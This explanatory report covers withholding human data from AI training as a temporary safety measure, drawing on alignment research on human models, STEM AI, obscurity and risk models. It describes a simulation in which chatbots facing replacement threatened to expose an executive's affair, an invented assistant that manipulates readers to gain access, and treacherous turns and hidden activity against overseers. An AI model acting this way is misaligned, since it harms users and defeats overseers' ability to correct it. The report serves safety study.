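# Withholding human data from AI as a temporary safeguard among several

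## What withholding human data means and why it was proposed

Withholding human data is a proposed safety measure for advanced artificial intelligence. Developers would keep information about people out of an AI system's training data, in the hope that a system that knows little about how people think would have trouble deceiving or manipulating them. AI safety researchers have discussed versions of the idea since at least 2019, and a law professor has proposed writing one into legislation.

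### The basic terms

Human data means text, images, records and feedback from which a system can learn how people think, speak and behave. Whether material counts depends on how much it reveals about people, not on who or what produced it. An automatic log of when the lights go on and off in an apartment block reveals a good deal about the tenants, while a formal proof reveals little about people in general, even though a person wrote it. A human model is whatever inside an AI system lets it predict or imitate human judgement and behaviour. Developers withhold human data to prevent a human model from forming.

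Data can reach an AI system at several points. In pretraining, the long first stage, the system adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts an enormous dataset well. Fine-tuning trains the system further on a smaller dataset, often examples of good answers or people's ratings of answers. Context is what the system reads while in use, such as a user's question, an attached document or a web page. It doesn't change the weights, but the system can draw on it while it remains in view. Withholding human data in the strict sense therefore means keeping it out of everything the system reads, for as long as the system runs. A laboratory that strips every novel and chat log from pretraining has not done this if users then paste their emails into the system.

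The practical tool at the pretraining stage is data filtering, which means removing chosen material from the training corpus before training starts. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used a classifier to find and remove potentially harmful information, then pretrained models from scratch on what remained. They filtered first because existing "unlearning" methods, which try to remove knowledge from a trained model, can struggle to do so completely without damaging other abilities. Knowledge of people would be a far larger and vaguer target than the harmful information Anthropic tried to remove.

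Withholding human data can be combined with other safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "defence in depth" for layering several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail.

### The case against human models

Human values are hard to write down, so much safety research has the AI learn them from what people say, choose or approve of. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives reasons to be wary of this approach and calls for more work on systems without human models. One reason is that people can audit a system's work more independently when the system has not learned what people like to see. Its other reasons concern manipulation and bugs.

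Kumar and Garrabrant picture the systems a team might build as points in a space, where distance measures how far a system departs from the intended design. A team building its first AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can handle most intellectual work) may well miss its target by some distance, through a coding error or confusion about what it is doing. Every system near the target therefore needs to be safe too. If the intended design uses human models, some nearby systems are dangerous. As Kumar and Garrabrant write, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space."

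In an example invented for this report, an assistant contains a component that takes a draft message and predicts how the reader will react. The designers included it so that the assistant could avoid giving offence. Someone then adds a loop that generates a thousand drafts, runs each through the predictor, and sends the one most likely to make the reader grant the assistant more access. The assistant now manipulates its readers, and the change took a few lines of code. A badly chosen reward in training might have had the same effect. An assistant without the predictor is much further from manipulation because it would have to acquire the predictor first.

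The same knowledge helps an AI do other things people would object to. Kumar and Garrabrant mention breaking into supposedly secure systems and hiding activity from overseers. Both are easier for a system that can infer which mistakes people make and which loopholes they overlook.

Kumar and Garrabrant's argument from bugs is mostly about how severe the consequences could be. Suppose a team means to build a system for one bounded task and by mistake builds one that pursues some objective without limit. Kumar and Garrabrant would rather that objective were something abstract, like solving puzzles, than anything close to what people care about. In their toy example, a system has learned in detail what people value, and a flipped sign makes it minimise what it should promote. A runaway puzzle solver could also be a catastrophe, but it would have no particular reason to bring about the things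 people most dread. Even a system that encodes human values correctly carries a risk, because outsiders who want leverage over it can threaten whatever it protects.

Kumar and Garrabrant state the general point in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Write K for what the system knows and P for human preferences. The standard definition is

I(K; P) = H(P) − H(P | K)

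where H(P) is the uncertainty about the preferences and H(P | K) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has K. If nothing in K bears on people, the two terms are equal and I is zero. A buggy system still acts on its knowledge, in ways nobody intended. But if its behaviour depends on human preferences only through K, that behaviour can carry no more information about P than K does, and with I near zero it cannot aim at what people want or fear. This is a way of thinking and not a measurement. Kumar and Garrabrant put no number on I, and it is hard to see how anyone would for a real system.

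Two further worries depend on how lifelike the AI's model of people becomes. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating such a simulation "mind crime". A system that predicts goal-directed people might also develop goal-directed parts, though Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds only a small risk.

The argument is only that, of two faulty systems, the one without a human model is preferable. Lacking a human model does not make a system safe. Kumar and Garrabrant say that their reasons are not decisive, and they acknowledge several difficulties, including how to tell a system what to do when it does not understand people.

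Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a similar idea. A "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. A behaviorist genie understands materials and machines but models minds, including its programmers' and possibly its own, only in some restricted way. This restricts the system's thinking instead of its data, which would be more thorough but much harder. The designers would need a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a human, even when the system was modelling something that people had merely affected. Much of the appeal of withholding data is that it requires no such detector.

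A comment below the entry raises an objection that also applies to Kumar and Garrabrant. The commenter finds it hard to imagine a team that has more or less solved AI control but runs into trouble because its system starts thinking about people. In the commenter's view, such a system has something deeply wrong with it that will probably do harm one way or another. This is a strong objection to relying on ignorance alone. But Kumar and Garrabrant assume that the first AGI may well have an undiscovered flaw. On that assumption, the flaw the commenter describes is the case to prepare for, and the question is whether keeping the system ignorant of people limits the damage enough to justify the drawbacks.

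### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes a plan of this kind, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which are methods for reading what goes on inside a model, to make sure it is not reasoning about anything outside those problems. The hope, as Kumar and Garrabrant describe, is that the model would be powerful enough to solve hard technical problems but much less able to trick anyone.

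Hubinger rates each of his eleven proposals on four criteria. His ratings of STEM AI are judgements, with no experiment behind them.

| Criterion | Meaning | Hubinger's judgement of STEM AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | People would be happy with a model that really pursued the training objective | Probably fails: in the limit, the best STEM problem-solvers would adopt subgoals that set them against humans |
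| Inner alignment | Training really produces a model that pursues that objective | Unclear; the absence of human modelling could make it easier |
| Training competitiveness | A team with a reasonable lead could afford the method without losing that lead | Depends on how hard STEM problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics |
| Performance competitiveness | The finished system serves the purposes people want advanced AI for | One of the biggest sticking points, though STEM problems alone could bring huge economic gains |

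The first two rows are compatible because Hubinger expects that a STEM model pushed to its theoretical best would be dangerous, but hopes that in practice developers can stop training from producing one. The sandbox alone would not ensure this, since a model that considers only STEM problems could still create other models that consider things outside them. Hubinger suggests that developers could either try to prevent the model from searching internally for ways to reach a goal, or make sure that any such search is "myopic", meaning that the model picks its outputs by a fixed standard and not by their consequences. Both approaches need transparency tools that work. STEM AI thus combines withholding data with inspecting the model, and Hubinger does not suggest that the choice of data alone would be enough.

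He also warns of the less obvious danger that a STEM AI could speed up the technology for building advanced AI without making the next system any more likely to be aligned. It cannot help with alignment research, because that would mean thinking about humans.

### Knowledge of people and knowledge of the tests

STEM AI withholds knowledge of people in general. A much narrower approach would withhold only information about the AI system itself, its developers and the tests they run on it. A 2023 post, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, argues for this.

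The post lists what a misaligned model would need to know to behave well in training and badly later. It would have to know that it is an AI in training and how the training procedure changes it. It would also need some idea of its own architecture, of what its overseers reward and watch for, and of how deployment differs from a test. If the overseers read its internal states, it would need to know roughly how such methods work. The author thinks a model could piece most of this together from a corpus that covers most of the internet, but almost certainly not from scratch. The post therefore proposes deleting the main forums for alignment discussion and the machine-learning papers on the main preprint server from the training data. The author roughly guesses that this would remove about 80% of the material that conveys such knowledge. Developers could later add alignment research back by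 fine-tuning models they had found safe, but would keep exact test protocols secret even from those models.

A model can have either kind of knowledge without the other. A model trained on every novel but no alignment research would learn a great deal about people and little about its own tests. A STEM model whose training data includes machine-learning papers might learn a lot about how researchers probe a network and almost nothing about the researchers. Removing knowledge of people also means removing far more data, because nearly all of a training set of trillions of words contains such knowledge, whereas alignment forums make up a tiny fraction of it.

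The narrower kind of withholding has a drawback that the 2023 author did not discuss, which is that deleting the whole literature also removes any examples of well-behaved AI in it. *Alignment Pretraining (2026)* describes an experiment on language models with 6.9 billion weights, pretrained on varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not erase them. Pretraining text about AI evidently affects a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge. However, the scores measure misaligned behaviour, not a model's ability to game its tests, which was the 2023 author's concern.

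A third proposal would withhold only some knowledge about people. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Skladany calls for "datarails", which are legal bans on particular kinds of training data. Skladany, who teaches law at Penn State, would have lawmakers ban training on research in behavioural economics and neuroscience, including work on framing effects, loss aversion, anchoring and other tendencies that make people easy to manipulate. He argues that a company can review a dataset before using it but cannot foresee every way of getting around limits on a chatbot's output. To enforce the ban, governments could require documentation, inspect random samples of training data and pay bounties to hackers who get a model to produce forbidden material.

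The ban would remove textbooks on human behaviour but leave other writing that shows the same behaviour. Skladany's own opening example illustrates the problem. In a simulation run by Anthropic, chatbots with access to an executive's email learned that they were about to be replaced, and often threatened to reveal his extramarital affair. A chatbot can learn why that threat might work from ordinary fiction, without any behavioural economics.

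### Systems that developers would have to build differently

Today's leading models are trained on human text. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, attribute the abilities of large language models to massive amounts of human-generated data, supplemented by fine-tuning on expert examples and human preferences. A system trained to predict what people write has a model of humans almost by definition. Filtering can remove a topic from the training text, but the remaining text still reflects the people who wrote it. Strict withholding would therefore require developers to build systems in another way.

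The obvious candidate is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Silver and Sutton's example is AlphaProof, a program that achieved a medal-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Silver's London start-up, which aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round.

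Silver and Sutton favour experience because they expect it to take AI beyond the limits of human knowledge. They do not plan to keep systems ignorant of people, and the agents they describe would learn from human data such as users' heart rates, sleep, exam results and reported satisfaction. They also note that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience. A developer who wanted strict withholding would therefore have to control the system's surroundings as well as its method of learning. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest one such setting, a virtual world generated by a program, as much less likely to produce a model of humans than human text and video.

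They also treat human modelling as a choice to make early and stick to, and as something to do very well or not at all. But developers have less control over what a system infers than over what data goes into it. Skladany concedes that an AI might discover human weaknesses just from how people communicate. The 2023 post grants that a superintelligent system might infer enough of the missing material to make removing it pointless, but replies that nobody knows this yet and that trying would take little effort. Both proposals leave open the possibility that the restriction will work only for a while.

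## How delaying an AI's understanding of people differs from preventing it

The claim that withholding human data works can mean two things. The prevention claim is that the system never gains a model of humans good enough to do harm with, however capable it becomes. The delay claim is that it does not gain one before a given time or level of capability. Under the delay claim, the period of protection runs from the system's first use until it gains such a model.

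To express the difference in symbols, let m(c) be the quality of a restricted system's model of people at capability c, and let m* be the quality at which such a model becomes good enough to do harm with.

Prevention: m(c) < m* for every c

Delay up to c₀: m(c) < m* for every c below c₀

A single counterexample at any level of capability refutes the claim that withholding human data prevents an AI from understanding people. If someone proved that a superintelligent system could reconstruct human psychology from a keyboard layout and a few circuit diagrams, that claim would be false. But a laboratory would learn nothing from the proof about the model it plans to train next year. To refute the claim that withholding data delays this understanding, a critic needs a system below capability level c₀ that already has a harmful model of humans.

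The claim that withholding human data delays an AI's understanding of people is easier to defend than the claim that it prevents it, because it is weaker. Without a figure, it means almost nothing, since even an afternoon counts as a delay. A developer who gives up on prevention and argues for delay therefore needs to estimate how long it will last and say whether the estimate is in time or in capability. For example, a delay of four capability doublings lasts two years if each doubling takes six months, but eight months if each takes two. The developer has some control over this, because a system's capability grows more slowly when nobody upgrades it.

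### Security through obscurity

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised the main objection to hiding facts about people from an AI. Developers who train an AI to answer questions hope it learns to answer honestly, but it might learn to predict what a person would say instead. Predicting earns the same reward wherever people judge correctly, and it may be easier to learn. One remedy is to tell the AI so little about people and its own training that it can't predict what they would say and falls back on honest answers. Christiano thought this was probably not a good remedy.

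His general worry was about "security through obscurity", a term from computer security for protection that fails once an attacker learns how the system works. His argument can be set out in five premises, the last of which he leaves implicit:

1. The AI is safe only while certain facts about people stay hidden from it.
2. Those facts are fixed. Developers cannot change human psychology the way they would change a stolen password.
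3. The AI's surroundings contain evidence of those facts. Anything people have made reveals something about how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them.
4. The AI keeps getting better at drawing conclusions from evidence.
5. The method has to keep working as the AI improves.

If the first four premises are true, the protection will probably end, but concluding that the method is bad also requires the fifth. Someone who claims only that withholding data delays the AI's understanding of people can accept premises 1 to 4 and reject premise 5, because they plan to rely on the AI's ignorance up to some point and on something else after that. Christiano said he strongly preferred approaches that work even if the AI has a good model of people. It is reasonable to require this of a permanent solution, but a temporary safeguard can be useful even if it doesn't meet that requirement.

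Christiano also described a leak that rejecting premise 5 does not address, in which information about people reaches a system during training even though developers withheld it. Training an AI to answer people's questions gives it enough information to infer how those people understand the world, whatever else the developers hide. For a chatbot trained on human ratings, the period of protection might end before it has any users. A system trained only against a proof checker never sees a human answer, so it avoids this leak. Christiano said that moderate leakage might be fine, but that relying on this would make him quite uncomfortable.

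He also conceded that hiding information about people defeats the particular arguments he had just given, in two other posts, for why honest answering is hard to train. He could imagine coming back to the idea if other approaches failed, but he was not yet that desperate.

Computer security specialists are less hostile to obscurity than the slogan "no security through obscurity" suggests. *Security Through Obscurity*, a 2008 post from CERIAS, Purdue University's information security centre, argues that people misuse the phrase, which its writer takes part of the blame for spreading. In its account, secrecy makes an attacker work harder and may expose the attacker, who has to probe the system to find out what is hidden. But secrecy cannot protect a system indefinitely, so nobody should depend on it as the main defence. MITRE's *CWE-656*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses,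 likewise accepts obscurity as one small part of defence in depth but considers it a significant risk as the primary means of protection.

Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, makes a more theoretical point that closely fits the distinction between prevention and delay. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, looked for codes that would withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman later assumed, more realistically, that attackers have limited computing power, and modern cryptography grew out of that step. But cryptographers still assume that attackers have unlimited ingenuity and will find any workable attack, and Pavlovic asks why nobody has relaxed that assumption too. Preventing an AI from understanding people would likewise require a safeguard that works against a learner of unlimited ingenuity, but a safeguard can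 delay that understanding by working only against learners up to a certain level. In security, where "every key has a lifetime", as Pavlovic puts it, promises of limited duration are normal.

The comparison also shows where withholding is weaker than a good key. In a comment below the CERIAS post, Ed Felten points out that a defender can calculate the odds of an attacker guessing a random key, but not the odds of guessing a secret algorithm. Similarly, nobody can calculate how long an AI will stay ignorant of people. Any figure would have to come from experiments, and existing experiments cover narrower subjects.

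Withholding data can also fail silently. The CERIAS author warns that an attacker who discovers a secret and keeps quiet can exploit it until someone notices. An AI might likewise work out what people are like and give no sign of it, and its developers would keep trusting a protection that had already ended. But a system that starts out ignorant may have to ask questions, collect records or try things out on its users before it understands them. Developers who watch for that behaviour have some chance of catching it.

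### Using ignorance for a while

In a conversation published in 2021, Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Thoughts on Human Models*, and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind discussed withholding human data as a temporary measure. Garrabrant wanted more research on AI that does physics or engineering without modelling people. Shah preferred to keep people closely involved in training, judging the AI's reasoning as well as its results, even though this teaches the AI a good deal about them. Neither thought that avoiding human models was likely to succeed. Shah believed his own approach had a good chance, while Garrabrant didn't expect any existing plan to work and so wanted to explore several.

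Shah thought the human-free system would be the lower-risk choice if it were somewhat smarter than people. The main fear about an AI at that level is a "treacherous turn", in which it behaves well until it can successfully act against its overseers. To do this, it needs a model of its overseers, which a system that has never thought about people doesn't have. Shah mostly accepted this argument for AI at that level.

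At much higher levels his ranking reversed, and he found the human-free system far more frightening. If it has goals, it will probably want more resources, which gives it a reason to study the outside world, including people. It could learn about them very quickly and then turn on them. We can at least hope that training under close human oversight has made a system really try to do what people want, but the human-free system would have had no such training.

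Garrabrant replied that he definitely did not want to use the approach forever. He saw it as a way to reach technology that would make a safer method possible. His example, which he called silly, was to turn Jupiter into a supercomputer, invent a way to scan brains, and run a vast network of simulated people consulting one another. He said that people need to get human values into the future at some point, which a system ignorant of people cannot do, and agreed that in a sense the approach only postpones the problem. Shah was fine with postponing it, though he began to say that something about it still worried him before dropping the point.

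Shah's worry deserves more attention than it got. If he is right, a restricted system may become more dangerous than an ordinary one once the protection ends. One reason, which Garrabrant himself gave, is that a system that doesn't learn from people how to reason has to find its own way through a long search, something like evolution, and may end up thinking in ways its developers struggle to follow. A developer who relies on a delay therefore has to consider what kind of system will be running when the delay ends.

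Garrabrant also thought overseers might notice when the delay was about to end. He expected them to find it much easier to tell thinking about physics from thinking about people than to tell honest thinking about people from the manipulative kind. Any sign of human modelling in a system that should not be modelling anyone is therefore a warning. Overseers would need tools to detect such modelling, and Garrabrant said only that 20 years of serious effort might produce them.

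### The argument for buying time

A 2023 post, *On excluding dangerous information from training*, argues explicitly for delay. It proposes removing knowledge that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons from the training data of leading models. The post disclaims any significant reduction in the risk from superintelligence and addresses the models that come before it. A model trained without the knowledge could still acquire it from the internet or elsewhere if it could act independently enough and learn quickly enough from what it read. It could also become strong enough to invent attacks by itself, without knowing what defences people had put in place. The post predicts that both abilities will arrive later than the point at which models would otherwise become dangerous, so removing the knowledge "could potentially buy significant time" for safety work, including work done with the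 help of powerful AI.

The structure of this argument also applies to knowledge of people, but the estimate does not. The post's examples of what to remove all come from cybersecurity: lists of known software flaws, techniques for exploiting them, and the tools used in the field. The author considers such material narrow, self-contained and easy for a classifier to recognise, and knowledge of people is none of these. The estimate also dates from 2023, when it was natural to assume that agents able to look things up for themselves were some way off. Such agents are now in everyday use.

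*Deep Ignorance* (2025), led by O'Brien, found that filtered models resisted a good deal of retraining on the missing subject. O'Brien (2026) is more cautious, for similar reasons, and worries that the earlier work was too optimistic. Attackers can fine-tune a filtered model on the missing material or give it the material to read. Aggressive filtering "may work for a time", he writes, but will not hold up as models improve. He is writing about dangerous technical knowledge in models that anyone can download and modify, where attackers actively try to undo the filtering. A developer who keeps a model on its own machines faces fewer such attempts. Still, O'Brien's judgement is that filtering provides only a delay, and he treats that as a reason to start work on something sturdier immediately.

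### Danger that builds up and danger that comes once

Whether a delay reduces the total risk depends on how the danger arises. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk comes from being in a particular condition and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid strike is more likely by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes.

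Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the same distinction in an economic model of how fast to develop frontier AI. The model works with hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance of serious harm per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard H gives a probability of harm of

P = 1 − e^(−H)

Suppose developers plan to use a restricted AI for five years and the danger builds up over that time, perhaps because the AI often deals with staff and customers and each interaction is a new chance to manipulate someone. In this invented example, the AI's hazard rate is 4% a year with a human model and 1% a year without one. The second rate is above zero because the AI can still do harm in ways that require no understanding of people.

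| How long the restriction holds | Cumulative hazard over five years | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 5 × 0.04 = 0.20 | 18.1% |
| Two years | 2 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.14 | 13.1% |
| All five years | 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 | 4.9% |

Each protected year removes 0.03 from the cumulative hazard. A restriction that fails after two years still removes 0.06, even if the developers made no use of the time, but the benefit does not grow afterwards. If the system stayed in service for 20 years, two years of protection would lower the total risk only from 55.1% to 52.3%.

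The same calculation can include Shah's worry. In the table, a system whose restriction has failed is assumed to be exactly as dangerous as one that never had it. If the hazard rate after the failure is instead 6% a year, the cumulative hazard is 2 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.06 = 0.20, the same as with no restriction. Any higher rate would make the temporary restriction worse than none.

Now suppose the danger comes once, when the system first understands people. Its developers have tested it only before that point, and they don't know how it will behave when it can suddenly predict them. Shah's scenario, in which the system learns about people very quickly and then turns on them, is an example. Say the chance of serious harm at that moment is 15%. If withholding data postpones the moment from the first year to the third and nothing else changes, the chance is still 15%.

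A delay can help in two ways. The developers may improve their other safeguards in the meantime, reducing the risk when the AI does come to understand people from, say, 15% to 8%. Or they may retire the system before then, which would avoid this danger. Even if the safeguards didn't improve, a 50% chance of retiring it in time would halve the risk from 15% to 7.5%.

A one-off danger may also grow during the delay. Developers usually keep improving a system's other abilities, so the system may be more capable by the time it understands people. Suppose two years of upgrades raise the danger from 15% to 25% if safeguards stay the same. Better safeguards that would have cut the danger from 15% to 8% now cut it from 25% to about 14%, so nearly all the benefit of waiting is lost. Developers could avoid this by holding the system's abilities steady during the delay, but they would then give up much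 of the reason for building it.

Real systems probably carry some of both dangers. Ordinary manipulation of users would build up over time, while an attempt to escape human control looks more like a single event. Gan's numerical scenario splits the hazard evenly between the two, which is a modelling choice rather than a finding.

### What developers do with the time

Training slides on nuclear security from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, treat a barrier as useful only if it delays an intruder for longer than the guards need to detect the break-in and respond. A fence that takes ten minutes to cut does not stop a thief when the guards need fifteen. Slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory add that the delay has to come after detection, and that any earlier delay is merely deterrence.

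Withholding human data mostly provides delay before detection, because the delay begins when the system enters service, not when someone sees it misbehave. Such delay would count for little by the guards' standard, but it is more useful to AI developers. Guards have a fixed plan and need only minutes to carry it out, while developers are still working out how to respond and can use the years before detection to invent better safeguards. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a 2026 essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues more generally that restraint in AI development matters because it provides the time that safety progress requires.

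Gan calls the amount of protection gained from a year's delay the central unknown. In the model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that reduces every later hazard by the same proportion. To estimate this effect, Gan uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that put the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development runs at full speed and at about 40% under outside risk assessment and government limits. Gan treats the second scenario as a one-year pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to account for the difference. By this calculation, each month of research at the usual effort, 5% of a laboratory's computing power, removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

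At that rate, cutting the one-off danger from 15% to 8% would take a little under eight months. If research is half as productive, it would take more than fifteen months, and if it is a tenth as productive, more than six years. Nobody has measured the true rate, so a two-year delay could be more than enough or far too short, and the developers might not know which when they start.

Effort matters as well as productivity. Gan assumes that half of what a laboratory normally learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power, because it comes from work such as studying models already in use. Gan also assumes that extra computing power brings diminishing returns. With one year of delay and the invented 15% danger, these assumptions give the following results.

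| Share of computing power spent on safety research for a year | Later hazard that remains | The 15% danger becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 9.2% |
| 5%, the usual share | 36% | 5.6% |
| 55%, with all capability research redirected to safety | 11% | 1.7% |

These figures favor withholding in an important way, because Gan's main scenario assumes that safety knowledge gained now keeps protecting later, stronger models. Developers of a restricted system would be studying a system that does not understand people, and would then have to use what they learned to control one that does. A technique for reading a model's internal states might still work on the second system, but a test that relied on the model being unable to guess what its examiners wanted would stop working just when developers needed it. People or other AI systems would also have to do most of the alignment research, since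 a system ignorant of people is poorly suited to help with it, as Hubinger noted of STEM AI.

Delaying a single ability at least sacrifices less than delaying powerful AI altogether, which is the subject of most writing on delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) lists longer exposure to other dangers, natural and man-made, among the disadvantages of superintelligence arriving later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Considering only the interests of people alive now, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. A restricted system could still produce science and medicine while its developers worked on safeguards, so waiting would forgo fewer of those benefits, though the restriction would itself make the system less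 useful.

A developer who cannot tell whether the danger builds up over time or comes once would do better to plan for the one-off case. Stronger safeguards and early retirement lower the risk in that case, and they also help if the danger builds up, because safeguards reduce the yearly risk and retirement reduces the number of years it applies. Delay without either measure helps only if the danger builds up. But retirement protects nobody if it comes after the system has worked out what people are like, so the developer needs some idea of what could lead to that and how soon.

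## What ends the period of protection

The period of protection ends when a system's model of people becomes good enough to do harm with. This requires a threshold, because knowledge of people is a matter of degree. People don't need protection from a program that has learned only that its users sleep at night, but they do need it from one that can predict which warning a tired reviewer will skip.

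### Grades of knowledge

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, split knowledge of a person into preferences (what the person wants), irrationalities (how the person falls short of pursuing it) and policy (what the person actually does). Preferences and irrationalities together determine behaviour, but behaviour does not reveal either of them. Someone who buys a lottery ticket every week may enjoy the ticket or may misjudge the odds. In symbols, with R for preferences, p for the person's way of making decisions, π for policy and H for uncertainty as before,

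H(R, p) > H(π)

An AI system can model people well enough to predict and manipulate them without modeling what they want or value.

To see which grade does most harm, Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that picks one video a day for a user from 1,000 random candidates. Its goal is that the user watches to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to preferences, such as genre, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Each user has ten matching numbers. If Δ_R is the distance between video and user on the preference features and Δ_p the distance on the irrationality features, then

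P(user watches to the end) = e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

The user benefits only from the match with their preferences. Watching is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to them, where zero is the value of whatever they would otherwise have done with the time. Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 simulated users.

| What the recommender knows at the start | How often users finish the video | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
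| Nothing | Under 40% at first, then rising | A loss, of middling size at first |
| Preferences only | Between 40% and 77% | The smallest loss at first, growing as it learns irrationalities |
| Irrationalities only | The same as with preferences only | The largest loss at first, shrinking as it learns preferences |
| Both | About 77% | A steady loss of about 2.4 |
| Both, but it picks what the user would like best | About 46% | A gain of about 3 |

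The recommender was most dangerous when it had information only about users' irrationalities. Such a system can only use tricks, whereas one with information only about users' preferences has to give them something they want. Both got people to finish videos equally often, so a developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the difference.

The result complicates the case for withholding human data, because the ignorant recommender initially did more harm than the one that knew users' preferences. Gorman and Armstrong partly built this in by assuming that satisfying preferences helps users and exploiting irrationalities doesn't. But the simulation also shows that a human model can do harm with only ten numbers per user and no language or theory of the mind.

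The threshold has to refer to a particular harm. Under one workable rule, the period ends when the system could get people to act against their own interests, or to let it past a safeguard, noticeably more often than a version with no information about people could. A recommender might reach that point within weeks, while a system that had to deceive an engineer might take longer because it would need to know what engineers check.

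An AI may be able to cause some kinds of harm without a model of humans. After Garrabrant's conversation with Shah, an audience member suggested that an AI that understood agents in general could attack whoever was running it without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant agreed that thinking about agents is already scary, though less so than thinking about people, and he worried that any very powerful system might have to reason about them. Shah said a developer taking this approach should probably exclude reasoning about agents too.

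### Three routes to the end

The last section used m(c) for the quality of a system's human model at capability c. That quality also depends on the system's evidence, so this section uses m(E, c), where E is everything the system has read that bears on people. Three things can raise m(E, c) to the harmful level m*.

The protection can end when someone supplies the missing data, such as when a customer fine-tunes the system on support chats, a user pastes in an email thread, an engineer connects a search tool, or people rate its answers. The amounts can be small, and a model can learn a fact about a user that the data never states. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on unrelated chat mixed with 500 examples whose answers always suited a user of one gender. The model learned the user's gender, though no example stated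 it. It already knew a great deal about men and women, so the experiment is weak evidence of how fast a system without that knowledge would learn human nature.

The system may also infer what people are like from material that seems to be about something else. *Thoughts on Human Models* points out that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever set them, and more if the setter adapted them from a practical human problem. Computer code also carries such information in its variable names and comments, and a scientific record shows what somebody thought worth measuring.

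Finally, protection can end without any new leaks, because a more capable system can learn more from the data it already has. Gorman and Armstrong explain this using "grounded" knowledge, meaning data that a system can connect to the things in the world it refers to. Their example is a web search by someone whose nose is still dripping after a fight. A program that matches keywords may count the search as a sign of flu, while one that understood the sentence would not. They warn that a system could store data it cannot interpret and then improve abruptly once it can.

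| Route | What grows | What to count | Developers' control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied data | E, on purpose or by carelessness | Tokens (word fragments) of human data let in, or interactions with people | Strong while they run the system themselves |
| Inference from leaks | E, as a side effect of the work | Records read or tasks completed | Partial, since they choose the inputs but may not notice what those reveal |
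| Growing capability | c | Computing power used in training or in thinking | They choose when to upgrade, but can't foresee what an upgrade will make legible |

Calendar time is missing from the table because it depends on the other units. Gorman and Armstrong's recommender shows how. In one version, each time a user abandons a video, the program learns one of that user's ten numbers at random, possibly one it already has. Collecting all ten would take on average

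10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29 abandoned videos.

Users abandon about 60% of videos at the start and 23% once the program has learned all ten numbers that describe the user. At one video a day, 29 abandoned videos would therefore take between seven weeks and a little over four months to collect. If the same ten numbers described everyone, a service with a million users would collect 29 in about ten seconds, so an estimate in months from a small trial would no longer apply after a large launch.

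### Inputs that carry nothing about people

The second and third rows of the table matter only if there are leaks to exploit. *Side-channels*, a post by the AI safety researcher known as Davidad, describes how to have none. Every input should be as likely in a universe where "octopus minds made of organosilicon" had built the AI and atoms obeyed the Bohr model, an early and mistaken picture of the atom, as it is in ours. The program should also run in a sealed environment with no clock, network access or source of randomness, on memory that corrects its own errors. It then computes a pure mathematical function, so the outside world can affect its result only through the inputs.

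Information theory explains why this would be so powerful. If a system computes its knowledge K from inputs X alone, then for any facts P about people

I(K; P) ≤ I(X; P)

where I is the mutual information introduced earlier. No amount of cleverness can extract from the inputs what they don't contain. If the right-hand side is zero, it stays zero for a superintelligence, and the developer has prevented an understanding of people and not merely delayed it. The condition has to hold for everything the system ever reads, though, and a single exchange with a user breaks it.

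Commenters doubted that real hardware could meet the standard. One noted that rounding errors can reveal how many processor cores shared a sum, and that each convention for storing numbers reveals a few more bits of information. These bits describe computers, not psychology, but they might help a system find a security hole. Another commenter noted that cosmic rays can flip bits in memory. Davidad responded by citing error rates of 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours. Training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, took one to three million device-hours, so the expected number of faults in a comparable run is between 0.0002 and 0.06. A random flip would also reveal nothing about life on Earth.

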